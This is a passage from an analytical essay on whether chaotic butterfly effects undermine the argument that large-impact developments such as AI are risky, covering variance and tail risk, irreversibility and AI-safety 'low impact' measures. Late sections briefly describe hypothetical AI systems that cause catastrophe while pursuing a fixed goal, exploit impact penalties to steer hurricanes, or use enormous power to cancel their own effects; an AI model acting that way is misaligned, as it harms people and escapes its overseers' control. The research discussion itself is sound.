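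Dictators, wars and republics are therefore almost equally common in the futures where Richard spares Angie and the futures where he kills her.

Shiller supports the third premise with rough numbers. On his assumptions, a quintillion human lives could add up to about 10³¹ different totals of wellbeing. A deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so if each order of one shuffled deck led to a different future, there would be around 10³⁶ futures for every total. A year of human births involves vastly more possibilities than a shuffled deck does.

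For the second premise, Shiller relies largely on the idea that later accidents overwhelm earlier ones. In his example, one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. We pick one and toss it, and whenever a coin lands against its bias, we switch to the other for the next toss. The choice of starting coin strongly affects the first few tosses, but the 100th toss matches that coin's bias only about 51% of the time. Starting with one coin rather than the other changes the probability of heads on the nth toss by 0.96ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. For n = 100, the change is about 0.017. (Shiller's preprint gives less than 0.01, which would be right for a comparison with an even chance.) By 1,000 tosses, it is about 10⁻¹⁸.

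The details of the future are very sensitive to an act because small differences grow exponentially, but the act's effect on the probabilities can shrink exponentially at the same time. I think this is the most important idea in the paper, although the argument has some weaknesses.

First, it requires genuine chance. In a deterministic world, each act leaves only one possible future, so there is no large sample of futures. Shiller acknowledges that it is unclear whether genuinely chancy events exist, but thinks the possibility is plausible enough to take seriously. Without such events, probabilities express only our ignorance, and it is a separate problem whether ignorance entitles us to treat two acts' outcomes as equally distributed.

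The huge number of futures also supports the argument less than it seems to. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, so a poll of a million golfers is no better than a poll of a thousand at showing what the whole country thinks. The argument therefore depends on its second premise. Even random error shrinks only with the number of *independent* members of the sample, and futures that begin with the same act share at least some of their history. If 10⁶⁷ futures were all independent, the typical error in the proportion containing a genocide would be at most about 10⁻³⁴. If they fell into a million clusters, and the futures in each cluster either all contained a genocide or all avoided one, the error could be about 0.0005, and few people would dismiss an extra 1-in-2,000 chance of genocide.

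Shiller's answer is that histories soon diverge so much that they have little in common. For sparing Angie to make a genocidal dictator more likely in the twentieth century, its effects would have to lean that way on average in 735, 951 and 1429, across histories in which different empires and religions had risen and fallen. That seems very unlikely over two thousand years, but the answer is much less convincing over ten, when most of the same governments and weapons would still be in place.

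Extinction poses a further difficulty because it is irreversible however it comes about. Shiller says that a lasting bias in the far future requires an effect that nothing later dissolves or reverses, and that routine acts are unlikely to have one. But a temporary bias can still make extinction more likely while it lasts. Suppose that each toss of the tails-biased coin also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending the game for good. Over 100 tosses, the game ends early about 6.0% of the time if we start with that coin and 3.7% of the time if we start with the other. If the game reaches the hundredth toss, our choice of starting coin has almost no effect on the result, but starting with the tails-biased coin made the game more likely to end before then.

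An act whose effects fade could still raise the total probability of extinction by making the next few years more dangerous. This does not save the objection, because someone would still have to show that going for milk makes the next few years more dangerous on balance. But we cannot show that an act is safe just by pointing out that its effects will eventually fade. For example, testing a dangerous virus in an insecure laboratory might not affect the probabilities a thousand years from now in the worlds where nothing goes wrong, but it could still raise the total probability of extinction.

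If the world is chancy, Shiller gives good reason to think that ordinary errands have close to merely chaotic effects on the distant future. He allows that some special acts push the future in a particular direction, and his argument isn't meant to cover them.

### Triggers and standing hazards

The nuclear close calls of 1962 and 1983 seem at first to count against this reply. If some errand had put a different officer in Arkhipov's or Petrov's place, there might have been a nuclear war. This makes the errand seem extremely dangerous.

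The errand would have been a *trigger*, an event that determines whether a catastrophe happens on a particular occasion. It could have had that effect only because of a *standing hazard*, a lasting arrangement that allows many different events to start the catastrophe. In 1983 the hazard consisted of missiles ready for launch, a warning system that could report sunlight as an attack, and very little time to decide what to do.

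Suppose, for illustration, that a country's warning system produces a serious false alarm once every ten years, and that one duty officer in five would respond in a way that leads to war. The probability of war by this route is then 2% a year, and about 64% over fifty years. An errand that delays a few people might reshuffle the duty roster and put a cautious officer on duty during the next false alarm instead of a rash one, or the reverse, but the probability is still 2% a year. If the country installs a second set of sensors that exposes nine out of ten false alarms before they reach the duty officer, the probability falls to 0.2% a year, and to about 10% over fifty years.

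Lorenz's first point about butterflies applies here. If one errand could have put the wrong officer on duty, so could countless others, including some that the traveller would have run instead. So giving up one errand doesn't make it less likely that the wrong officer will be on duty. Better sensors reduce the danger from all of these triggers, even though nobody can list them.

The same change to a duty roster can raise the risk of war, as judged beforehand, in one case but not in another. If a commander knowingly assigns a reckless officer to the night shift, the risk rises because the choice is connected to how the officer would respond to an alarm. If someone's errand accidentally puts that officer on the night shift, the probability of war, as judged before the errand, was no higher than it would have been otherwise. If a war follows, the errand is still one of its causes. The reply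 to the butterfly-effect objection concerns what people can reasonably expect when they choose, so it is compatible with saying that an innocent errand started a war.

An action can also make a catastrophe more likely without causing one. For example, putting the Soviet warning system into service before it was reliable made an accidental nuclear war more likely, although no war followed.

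## When does a wider spread of outcomes mean a greater risk?

Some effects change the distribution of outcomes, unlike merely chaotic ones. A *high-variance action* is one that widens this distribution, compared with not taking the action. A defender of the large-impacts argument could say that developments with large impacts are high-variance actions and errands are not. But the defender must then show that the wider distribution makes catastrophe more likely, since widening a distribution doesn't always do so.

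### Doubling the spread

Suppose again that outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a catastrophe is any outcome below −4. An action then doubles the standard deviation to 2 without changing the mean. The threshold is now two standard deviations below the mean instead of four, so the probability of catastrophe rises from about 0.003% to 2.3%, a roughly 700-fold increase.

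For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of falling below a threshold t depends only on

k = (μ − t)/σ

The risk falls as k increases. An action that doubles σ leaves the risk unchanged if it also doubles the distance between the mean and the threshold. In the example, the mean would have to rise from 0 to 4, which gives k = (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and a probability of 0.003% again. If the mean rose by more than 4, the action would make catastrophe less likely despite doubling the spread.

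The effect also depends on where the threshold is. With the mean still at 0, doubling the standard deviation only about doubles the probability of an outcome below −1, from 16% to 31%, and it reduces the probability of an outcome below +1 from 84% to 69%. More spread can therefore help people who will probably suffer a disaster anyway, such as a patient with a usually fatal disease who tries a drug with unpredictable effects.

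The factor of 700 is specific to the normal distribution, in which extreme outcomes are very rare. If the probability of an outcome worse than −x were proportional to 1/x³, doubling the scale of the distribution would multiply the risk by only eight.

AI Impacts concedes that its argument about which developments are worth influencing is a heuristic that "isn't strictly true". The inference from spread to risk is also a heuristic, because risk depends on the average, the threshold and the shape of the distribution as well as the spread.

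### Spreading outcomes without changing the average

We can separate the effect of spread from the effect of a better or worse average by holding the average fixed. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, defined a *mean-preserving spread* as a change that moves probability from the centre of a distribution towards both tails without changing the mean. Their version changes the probabilities of four outcomes. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) use a simpler version with three, moving probability from one outcome to a worse one and a better one.

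Rothschild and Stiglitz wanted to know when one prospect is riskier than another with the same mean. They considered four possible answers:

- it equals the other prospect plus random noise
- every risk-averse person prefers the other prospect
- it has more weight in its tails
- it has a larger variance

They argued that the first three are equivalent, if "more weight in its tails" covers any series of mean-preserving spreads, and that the variance criterion is different. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing Risk: I. A Definition – Comment*, corrected an error in their proof and found that all the conclusions still hold.

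A risk-averse person, in this sense, has a concave utility function, so each extra unit of something good adds less utility than the one before. Suppose that utility is the square root of income. A certain income of 26 gives a utility of about 5.1. An equal chance of 16 or 36 has the same average income but an average utility of (4 + 6)/2 = 5, because losing 10 lowers utility more than gaining 10 raises it.

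The general proof is short. Let X be the original prospect and X + Z the wider one, where the noise Z averages zero whatever the value of X. For any concave utility function U, Jensen's inequality gives

E[U(X + Z) | X] ≤ U(X)

Averaging both sides over X shows that the wider prospect has an expected utility no higher than the original.

A mean-preserving spread can reduce the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that any outcome below −4 is a catastrophe, and that the only such outcome is −5, which has a probability of 10%. If the −5 is replaced with equal chances of −3 and −7, the mean stays the same, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 10% to 5% because −3 is above the threshold.

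But the remaining catastrophes are worse. If we measure how far each outcome falls below −4, and count outcomes above −4 as zero, the average shortfall rises from 10% × 1 = 0.10 to 5% × 3 = 0.15. Rothschild and Stiglitz's conditions imply that a mean-preserving spread never reduces this average, whatever the threshold. Two standard measures of financial risk differ in the same way. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability, and Expected Shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases. The relations in *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) imply that a mean-preserving spread never reduces Expected Shortfall, though it can reduce Value-at-Risk.

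The counterexample works only because there is an outcome worse than −5. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, a mean-preserving spread cannot replace it with equal chances of something better and something worse, and so cannot make it less likely. This helps the defender, but the spread might affect only the good outcomes and leave the probability of extinction unchanged. "Catastrophe" also includes irrecoverable collapses, some worse than others, so the counterexample still applies to catastrophe as a whole.

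### What variance says about the tail

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 100. The buyer has a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of gaining 99. The seller's results are the reverse. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 99, but if a catastrophe is a loss of more than 4, the seller has a 1% risk of catastrophe and the buyer has none. You can't tell from the variance which of them faces that risk, because variance counts deviations above and below the mean equally.

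It does, however, limit how large the risk can be. Cantelli's inequality says that for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any positive k,

P(X ≤ μ − kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) give a one-line proof in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*. Let Z = (μ − X)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity (1 + kZ)²/(1 + k²)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z is at least k. The probability that Z is at least k therefore cannot exceed the quantity's average, which is (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)², or 1/(1 + k²).

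If outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of an outcome of −4 or worse is at most 1/17, or 5.9%. This limit is almost 2,000 times the probability for a normal distribution. No general formula based on the mean and variance can give a lower limit, because one distribution reaches the limit exactly, as Pinelis (2010) points out in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli*. In this case, that distribution gives −4 with probability 1/17 and +¼ with probability 16/17.

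Knowing something about the shape of the distribution lowers the limit. These are the maximum probabilities of an outcome of −4 or worse when the mean is 0, worked out from the formulas that Ion and colleagues list, with the exact probability for a normal distribution in the last row:

| Shape of the distribution | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 5.9% | 20% |
| Symmetric | 3.1% | 12.5% |
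| Single peak | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Normal (exact) | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The limits all rise when the standard deviation doubles, but the actual risk may not. The ticket buyer's position shows that a large variance doesn't guarantee any minimum risk. If we learn that a development has a small variance and a good average, we can be confident that catastrophe is unlikely. A large variance removes that reason for confidence, but we still don't know whether the development is more like buying the ticket or selling it.

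The defender therefore needs some reason to expect large changes to add probability to the bad tail in particular.

### Outcomes that cannot be reversed

One reason a wider spread can mean a greater risk is that some catastrophes are permanent. Suppose that the state of the world starts at 0 and drifts randomly, with no overall trend, so that its standard deviation after a century is 2. The probability that it is below −4 at the end of the century is 2.3%. But it could also fall below −4 earlier and recover by the end. If −4 is a point of no return, that recovery is impossible, so the risk is the probability of reaching −4 at any time during the century. Without a point of no return, a path that reaches −4 would be equally likely to finish above or below it, so this probability is twice as large, about 4.6%. If the standard deviation is 4 instead of 2, it rises to 32%.

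Extinction fits this model because humanity could flourish for a century and then go extinct, but could not recover from extinction. Because extinction is permanent, nobody could learn from it and do better next time, whereas engineers have made flying much safer by investigating crashes and correcting their causes.

But some good outcomes may also be permanent. Suppose the drift also stops for good if the world reaches +4, where people are so secure that catastrophe is no longer possible. The world is then equally likely to reach −4 or +4 first. If security requires reaching +12 instead, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. In both cases, a stronger drift makes catastrophe more likely within the next century because the world reaches one of the two endpoints sooner, but it doesn't change the probability that catastrophe ever happens.

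The eradication of smallpox is a modest example of a lasting improvement, though it isn't completely secure, because two laboratories still keep the virus. Nobody knows whether a civilisation can ever make itself permanently safe. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to expect a wider spread of outcomes to mean more risk over a fixed period, but a weaker reason to expect this over the whole future.

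### Starting near the good end

Large changes would also be dangerous if the world is already close to the best it could be. Suppose that the possible states of the world follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the present state is at 2, better than about 98% of them. We can represent a random change by

new state = 2c + √(1 − c²) × luck

where luck is a random draw from the same distribution. If c is 1, nothing changes. If c is 0, the new state has nothing to do with the present one. Taking a catastrophe to be any state below −2, we get:

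| Size of the change | Average new state | Chance of ending up worse off | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (c = 0.99) | 1.98 | 56% | practically 0 |
| Large (c = 0.5) | 1 | 88% | 0.03% |
| Complete (c = 0) | 0 | 98% | 2.3% |

A larger change lowers the average and widens the spread, and both make catastrophe more likely. Most of the same changes would improve a world that started at −2.

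In one obvious sense, the present state is near the good end of the range of possible states. Eight billion people need breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures and a harvest every year, and very few arrangements of the matter on the Earth's surface would provide all three. Similarly, a large random edit to a working computer program will almost certainly break it.

However, people don't choose their technologies and institutions at random. They try things, keep what works and abandon much of what doesn't, and some very large changes have brought enormous gains. In 1800, more than four in ten children died before their fifth birthday, compared with about one in 25 today. An Englishman in 1780 could have known that his country was richer than almost any before it, but not how much better things could get. He might have wrongly concluded that it was about as well off as a country could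 be, and that large changes would mostly do harm.

These gains are better evidence about the average effect of large changes than about the risk of catastrophe. Industrialisation made nuclear weapons possible, so it may have both raised the average outcome and made the worst outcomes more likely. Historical records are also biased, because nobody would be alive to write about an extinction. Even without that bias, two centuries is a short time in which to observe a rare event. If industrial civilisation had carried a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, it would still have had an 82% chance of surviving for 200 years.

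### Harm that grows faster than the shock

When harm grows faster than the size of a shock, one large shock does more damage than several small ones that add up to the same size. For example, a healthy adult, who has about five litres of blood, can donate half a litre four times in a year with no lasting harm, but losing two litres at once can be fatal.

In this case, more variable shocks also do more damage on average. Let the harm from a shock be the square of its size. Then

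average harm = (average size)² + variance

Suppose the harm from a shock is the square of its size. If every shock has a size of 2, the harm is always 4. If shocks have a size of 0 or 4 with equal probability, the average size is still 2, but the average harm is 8. The wider spread raises average harm for the same reason that it lowers average utility when utility is concave.

This pattern seems likely for disasters that affect whole societies, because recovery usually depends on help from elsewhere. A country whose harvest fails can buy food from its neighbours, but if harvests fail everywhere at once, nobody has food to sell and stocks soon run out. A global shock could therefore do much more harm than the same losses spread over different places and years.

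The harm from a shock can't keep growing with its size, because a shock can't kill more people than there are. Suppose that any shock larger than 10 kills everyone. If a shock is sure to be of size 12, extinction is certain. If it instead has equal chances of being 8 or 16, its average size is the same, but the probability of extinction falls to 50%. More variable shocks are therefore more dangerous when a typical shock is survivable, but they can be less dangerous when it isn't.

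Dividing a large change into small ones is not always safer. In September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night. Switching a tenth of the cars each month would have made each change smaller, but it would have killed a great many people. Small steps are safer only if each intermediate stage is safe and people have time to recover or turn back before the next step.

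## Can "large impact" be defined so that butterfly effects do not count?

The defender of the large-impacts argument needs a definition of "large impact" that includes high-variance actions but not trips for milk. AI safety researchers have looked for a similar definition because they hoped to build AI systems that carry out a task while changing little else, and they needed to define the large impacts such systems should avoid. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) made a detailed early attempt in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*.

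Armstrong and Levinstein accept the objector's premise that, physically, everything anybody does or fails to do has an impact. Most of the differences don't matter, but some do. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They accept that the breakfast had a large effect, but they don't want to call it high impact, because many minor things could have swung such a close election. They therefore ask which changes somebody could have predicted.

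### Comparing probabilities cell by cell

Their first definition has three steps. The first is to compare X, the event that somebody takes the action, with "not X", the event that they don't.

The second step is *coarse-graining*, which groups detailed states of the world into classes, or cells, that count as the same for the purpose at hand. Without it, every action would look like a total change, because no exact arrangement of particles is possible both with the action and without it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all the measurements belong to the same cell, V.

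The third step is to find how much the action changes the probability of each cell, and take the largest change:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

Suppose the only cells are "Alice wins" and "Bob wins". If nobody can tell which way apricots will push the voter, each candidate's chance of winning is the same whatever the voter eats. R is then zero, even though the breakfast decides the election.

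Suppose each harvest in a farming district falls into one of five cells, with scores from −2 to +2. Somebody might walk a dog across the fields in January, which changes the weather that summer. The farmers might instead plant a new seed that does very well in some conditions and fails in others, or install irrigation that guarantees a normal harvest.

| Harvest (score) | No action | Dog walk | New seed | Irrigation |
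|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (−2) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Poor (−1) | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Normal (0) | 50% | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| Good (+1) | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Record (+2) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| R | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the walk leaves the weather unrelated to what it would have been otherwise, the harvest ends up in a different cell 62.5% of the time. R is still zero, because the walk's effects are merely chaotic. The new seed is a high-variance action, and its R is 0.1.

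Irrigation has the highest R, although it makes the harvest safer, because R measures any change in the outcome distribution, including improvements. This definition answers the butterfly-effect objection, but it doesn't show that large impacts are dangerous.

R also has a technical flaw. If an action moves the world from one set of a million equally likely cells to a different million, no cell's probability changes by more than one in a million. R is therefore tiny, even though none of the original cells is still possible. Armstrong and Levinstein were mainly worried about a powerful AI that steers the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, and R detects this well because a few cells become much more likely. It is worse at detecting an action that spreads probability over many cells.

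Adding up the changes and halving the total solves this problem. The result is Shiller's probability shift, which is 1 in the example with millions of cells and 0.2 for the new seed. An action can never raise the probability of a catastrophe by more than the action's probability shift, however many cells the catastrophe covers. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong proposed adding up the changes over all the cells.

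The same post explains why we have to estimate the probability of each cell with the action and without it before subtracting. Suppose an action will move a hurricane, but nobody knows where. A direct estimate of the difference between the two worlds will be large, because the hurricane will be somewhere else. But if we estimate the two distributions first, we will find that the action doesn't change any place's chance of being hit.

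A definition meant to exclude butterfly effects can easily let them back in. Naiff and Goel (2023) say in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, that only predictable impact should count. But one formula they offer as an illustration takes the average distance between the world with the action and the world without it, which includes butterfly effects. If the harvests with and without each action are unrelated, the dog walk scores 0.75, the new seed 1 and the irrigation 0.5, so walking a dog counts as a larger impact than irrigating the district.

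### Unpredictable direction, predictable spread

As with the dog walk, nobody can predict whether the new seed will make next year's harvest better or worse. But the farmers can predict that failed and record harvests will both become more common. A defender who wants to say that large changes are dangerous needs a definition of "large impact" that includes effects like this, whose spread is predictable even though their direction is not.

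Comparing whole distributions detects them, as the table shows, but comparing averages can miss them. The average score is zero with either seed, even though the variance rises from 0.5 to 1.2.

This matters for Armstrong and Levinstein's second definition, which is based on how informative the action is. If an AI has a high impact, you should learn more about the future from finding out whether anyone switched it on than from most other facts. To measure this, they take many utility functions, which score the future in different ways, and find the largest difference that X makes to the expected value of any of them. If the only utility function is the harvest score, the new seed makes no difference. If another is 1 when the harvest fails and 0 otherwise, its expected value rises from 0 to 0.1. By Rothschild and Stiglitz's result, the expected value of any strictly risk-averse utility function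 would change as well. Expected values are therefore enough to detect the change if the set includes the right utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to cover more or less everything that people may care about, which would presumably include avoiding famine.

Their formula also uses the largest difference given any collection of other facts. If those facts include that the voter will choose Alice if and only if he eats apricots for breakfast, and the election is otherwise tied, then his breakfast decides the election and has a high impact under the formula. To avoid this, someone has to exclude such facts from the collection.

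The third definition depends on whether anyone could later detect that the action took place. Armstrong and Levinstein say that if we cannot tell from all the evidence we now have whether a particular person lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. By the reasoning about conception, a different set of people would be alive today without this Londoner. But we can't see the difference because we have no world without the Londoner to compare with ours.

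In the farming district, a historian with ten years of harvest records would have an 89% chance of finding a failed or record harvest, which would prove that the farmers had planted the new seed. No number of harvest records would reveal the dog walk. However, an observer who knew everything about the future world might always be able to detect an action. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest measuring how large a random sample of the evidence the observer would need to detect it. They don't discuss the problem that detectable things can be unimportant, such as initials carved in a rock, which may be legible for centuries.

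They also consider comparing the means, variances and peaks of the two distributions, regardless of which worlds they contain. This would catch the new seed immediately. But they warn that two distributions could look formally similar even if one consisted of worlds that an AI had reshaped for its own ends.

### How many actions can have large predictable effects?

If "large impact" means a large predictable effect, the objector could still reply that every action has one. *The piranha problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is impossible under certain conditions. The paper responds to social science studies claiming that shark attacks, football results and many other seemingly irrelevant things have large effects on how people vote. The butterfly effect means only that small changes can have large effects, whereas these studies require the effects to be predictable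 too. Many large effects would interfere with one another, like piranhas in a tank, so few could remain both large and predictable.

The simplest result limits how many causes can each have a correlation of t or more with the same outcome, if the causes are uncorrelated with each other. The square of a cause's correlation with the outcome is the share of the outcome's variance that a straight-line prediction from the cause accounts for. Because the causes are uncorrelated, their shares add up to at most 100%. Each share is at least t², so there can be at most 1/t² such causes. For t = 0.1, each cause accounts for at least 1% of the variance, so there can be at most 100.

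Suppose that each of the world's 8 billion people tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go out today. At most 100 of those decisions could have a correlation of 0.1 or more with the size of the world's population in 2226. A correlation of 0.1 means that going out rather than staying in changes the average population in 2226 by a fifth of a standard deviation. All the other decisions must have smaller predictable effects.

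The theorem doesn't limit counterfactual differences. Suppose that a thousand people each toss a fair coin, and that Alice wins the election if the number of heads is even. If any one coin had landed the other way, the winner would have been different. But knowing how one coin landed doesn't help us predict who won, so each toss has zero correlation with the result.

The condition that causes be uncorrelated is stricter than it sounds. Tosh and colleagues give an example in which any number of causes can each have a correlation of at least t with the outcome, as long as each pair of causes has a correlation of t², which is only 0.01 when t is 0.1. People's actions are often correlated at least this much, because they watch the same news and face the same prices. In such cases, the correlation with the outcome may come mostly from whatever the actions have in common. For example, if everybody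 buys candles before a storm, each purchase predicts the storm damage without causing it.

Correlation also misses changes in spread. If the farmers toss a coin to choose their seed, the coin has no correlation with the harvest score, because the average is the same either way. A second theorem avoids this problem by using *mutual information*, which is how much learning the cause reduces our uncertainty about the outcome:

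I(cause; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | cause)

Here H is the entropy in bits, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Before we know which seed the farmers chose, the entropy of the harvest is 1.92 bits. Learning the choice reduces it to 1.81 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.11 bits. Mutual information is zero only if the cause makes no difference to the probabilities of the outcomes.

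Tosh and colleagues prove that at most H/α mutually independent causes can each provide α bits or more about an outcome with entropy H. So at most 17 independent choices could be as informative about the harvest as the choice of seed. The limit also applies to rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, and there are independent coin tosses that each change this to 0.05% or 0.15%, depending on how the coin lands. The catastrophe's entropy is about 0.0114 bits and each toss provides about 0.00019 bits, so there can be at most 60 such tosses. Billions of independent errands therefore cannot each triple the risk of the same catastrophe.

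This limit helps the defender by ruling out a world in which every errand has a large predictable effect on human survival. But the theorem doesn't identify which actions have large effects, or show that any do. The limit also depends on how we describe the outcome. A description made up of a billion yes-or-no facts can have up to a billion bits of entropy, which leaves room for a vast number of informative causes. These may include what I ate for breakfast, if enough of the facts are about the state of my kitchen.

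### Who chooses the cells?

Going out for milk makes it far more likely that the fridge will contain milk. If one of the measurements is whether this fridge contains milk, the errand has an R close to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude measurements that are too directly connected with the action, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, but somebody has to decide which connections are too direct.

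A seemingly neutral choice of cells, such as the positions of large physical objects, doesn't work either. Naiff and Goel retell a case from Armstrong in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which changes the orbits of the planets over a billion years. This change displaces far more mass than the death of every human being would. We still consider the deaths the larger impact because we care more about people than orbits. The cells therefore have to reflect what people value.

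Choosing cells that are too detailed can also hide a serious harm. *Low impact*, an article on the wiki Arbital, asks whether counting only foreseeable impacts would make it acceptable to release poisons as long as you don't know who will get hurt. Suppose a poison gives each of 100,000 townspeople an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. If we look at them one at a time, each person's probability of survival falls by only 0.0001. If we count deaths in the whole town, about ten people will die, and the chance that at least one will is over 99.99%. A definition can therefore count the poison as a large impact if its cells include the number of deaths and it doesn't require us to foresee who will die.

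The defender could avoid these difficulties by using just two cells, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". R would then be the change in the probability of catastrophe. But the claim that AI will have large impacts would then mean that AI will greatly change the risk of catastrophe, and nobody could accept that without already having a view about the risk. The large-impacts argument was attractive because it seemed to require no such view. To keep this advantage, the defender needs cells that don't mention catastrophe but are broad enough that ordinary errands don't count as large impacts. The cells could, for example, be defined by the size of the economy or by who holds power. The defender would then have to argue separately that large changes in those cells are dangerous.

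### How later measures treat chaos

Later researchers mostly changed what they compare. *Attainable utility*, as Naiff and Goel describe it, measures how much an action changes an agent's ability to achieve each goal on a list, compared with doing nothing. A dog walk changes next summer's weather, but not how well the agent can expect to do at chess or cooking, so its chaotic effects hardly count. But the measure compares expected values, so it can miss a wider spread of outcomes unless one of the goals is sensitive to it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also compares expected values with those of doing nothing at each step.

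Other measures score an action by what the agent can no longer bring about afterward. The simplest version gives the highest score to any action that leaves the agent unable to reach the state the world would otherwise have been in. If a "state" includes the exact weather, the dog walk gets the same score as destroying a city, so this measure also needs coarse-graining.

According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), existing impact measures work only in relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, small simulations that resemble board games. The measures require an observer who can see the state of the environment, and nobody can see the full state of the real world. Success in a grid world is also weak evidence that a measure can handle butterfly effects, because grid worlds usually contain little or no chaos.

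Some recent definitions avoid the problem by counting only specified direct effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects for insuring AI agents. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for the next state of a designated item, such as a financial ledger or a database, and the agent can't freely undo the change. Like Armstrong and Levinstein's definition, this one compares distributions, but its cells are fixed by contract and it looks only one step ahead, so chaos has no time to develop. That may suit an insurer, but the large-impacts argument is about the long run.

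*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades agents by how far they can reshape their surroundings, from those that only observe to those with almost full control. A butterfly would rank near the bottom, even if its flight led to a storm, because it controls almost nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to care about control in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which establishes conditions under which an AI that pursues a fixed goal provably tends to cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Random behaviour also changes the future, so the danger in their model comes from competence rather than from changing the future. But grading agents by control would miss the danger from a careless laboratory that releases a virus it can't control.

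### Whose predictions count?

R depends on who estimates the probabilities. If the cook knows that apricots will make the voter choose Alice, R for the breakfast is 1 instead of 0. This fits the case, since a cook who deliberately picks the winner seems to have had a high impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's reason for excluding the breakfast fits it less well. They excluded it because many other small things could have swung the election, which is just as true when the cook knows.

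They see an advantage in the forecaster's limitations. If an AI can't predict the chaotic results of its actions, it will give each cell similar probabilities with and without the action, which helps to separate small accidental impacts from large deliberate ones. The disadvantage is that as the forecaster improves, it may predict more and more impact from the same action. A perfect forecaster in a deterministic world would give probability 1 to one cell with the action and to one cell without it, so R would be 1 for any errand that ever changed the cell.

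A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* objected that an AI with such a measure would use enormous power to cancel its own butterfly effects and keep the world on the path it would otherwise have taken. An AI that can't foresee these effects has no reason to do this, since its two distributions already match. The objection is much stronger against an AI that can foresee them. *Low impact* describes the opposite failure, in which the AI's measure already counts every action as having the maximum impact on the weather, so the AI incurs no extra penalty for sending a hurricane anywhere it chooses.

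For one chaotic system, the logistic map, we can calculate exactly how good a forecaster would have to be. Suppose the range of y, the rescaled population, is divided into 1,024 equal slots, and a biologist knows which slot the population is in but considers every value within it equally likely. The range of possible values doubles in width each generation, so after ten generations every value of y is equally likely. From then on, the biologist's probability of a crash is 6.4% whichever slot the population started in, and R for adding an animal is zero. As with Lorenz's forecasts, measuring a thousand times more finely would delay this by only about ten generations.

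Park (2025), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, applies the same reasoning to Lorenz's butterfly. In a deterministic world, each exact way of flapping or not flapping either leads to a tornado or doesn't. After enough time, the proportion that leads to a tornado is almost the same for flapping as for not flapping. The tornado may therefore depend on the flap, although its probability doesn't. Unlike Shiller's argument, this one doesn't require genuine chance, but it does require us to describe the flap in ordinary terms. The description "a flap of the kind that leads to a tornado" would let us predict the tornado perfectly, but Park notes that we would need "god-like abilities" of prediction to pick out such flaps.

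Park assumes a system with one fixed long-run distribution, as in the simplest models of chaos. Human history may have no such distribution. *Does butterfly affect?* suggests a test that could apply more widely. The test adds a little random noise to the system at all times and measures how far the flap shifts the whole range of possible worlds. Typically, the effect of one flap will be too small to distinguish from the noise.

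A forecaster can also miss a large impact out of ignorance. When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, nobody had a reason to expect damage to the ozone layer, so an R calculated at the time would have been close to zero for that outcome. Chemists corrected this ignorance in the 1970s. A similar discovery probably won't let us predict which errands will cause tornadoes next year, because, as AI Impacts points out, chaos limits what any intelligence can forecast from slightly uncertain measurements.

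The defender could therefore use the probabilities of the best forecaster who could exist, rather than the chooser's own. This would exclude the dog walk's effect on distant weather and include the damage to the ozone layer. But we have to choose before we know what that forecaster would say. In 1930, people could not distinguish an effect that research could have revealed from one that no research could ever reveal.

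## Are we entitled to assume that unforeseeable effects cancel out?

The reply to the butterfly-effect objection depends on the assumption that going out for milk doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. Shiller's argument for this requires genuine chance, and Park's requires a system with a fixed long-run distribution. Human history may have neither. Most people would call the errand neutral anyway, because they have no reason to think that going out endangers civilisation more than staying in. Philosophers disagree about whether lacking such a reason is enough to justify calling it neutral. They call this problem *cluelessness*, the inability to say which of two actions has better consequences overall because nobody can foresee most of them.

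### A drop in the ocean

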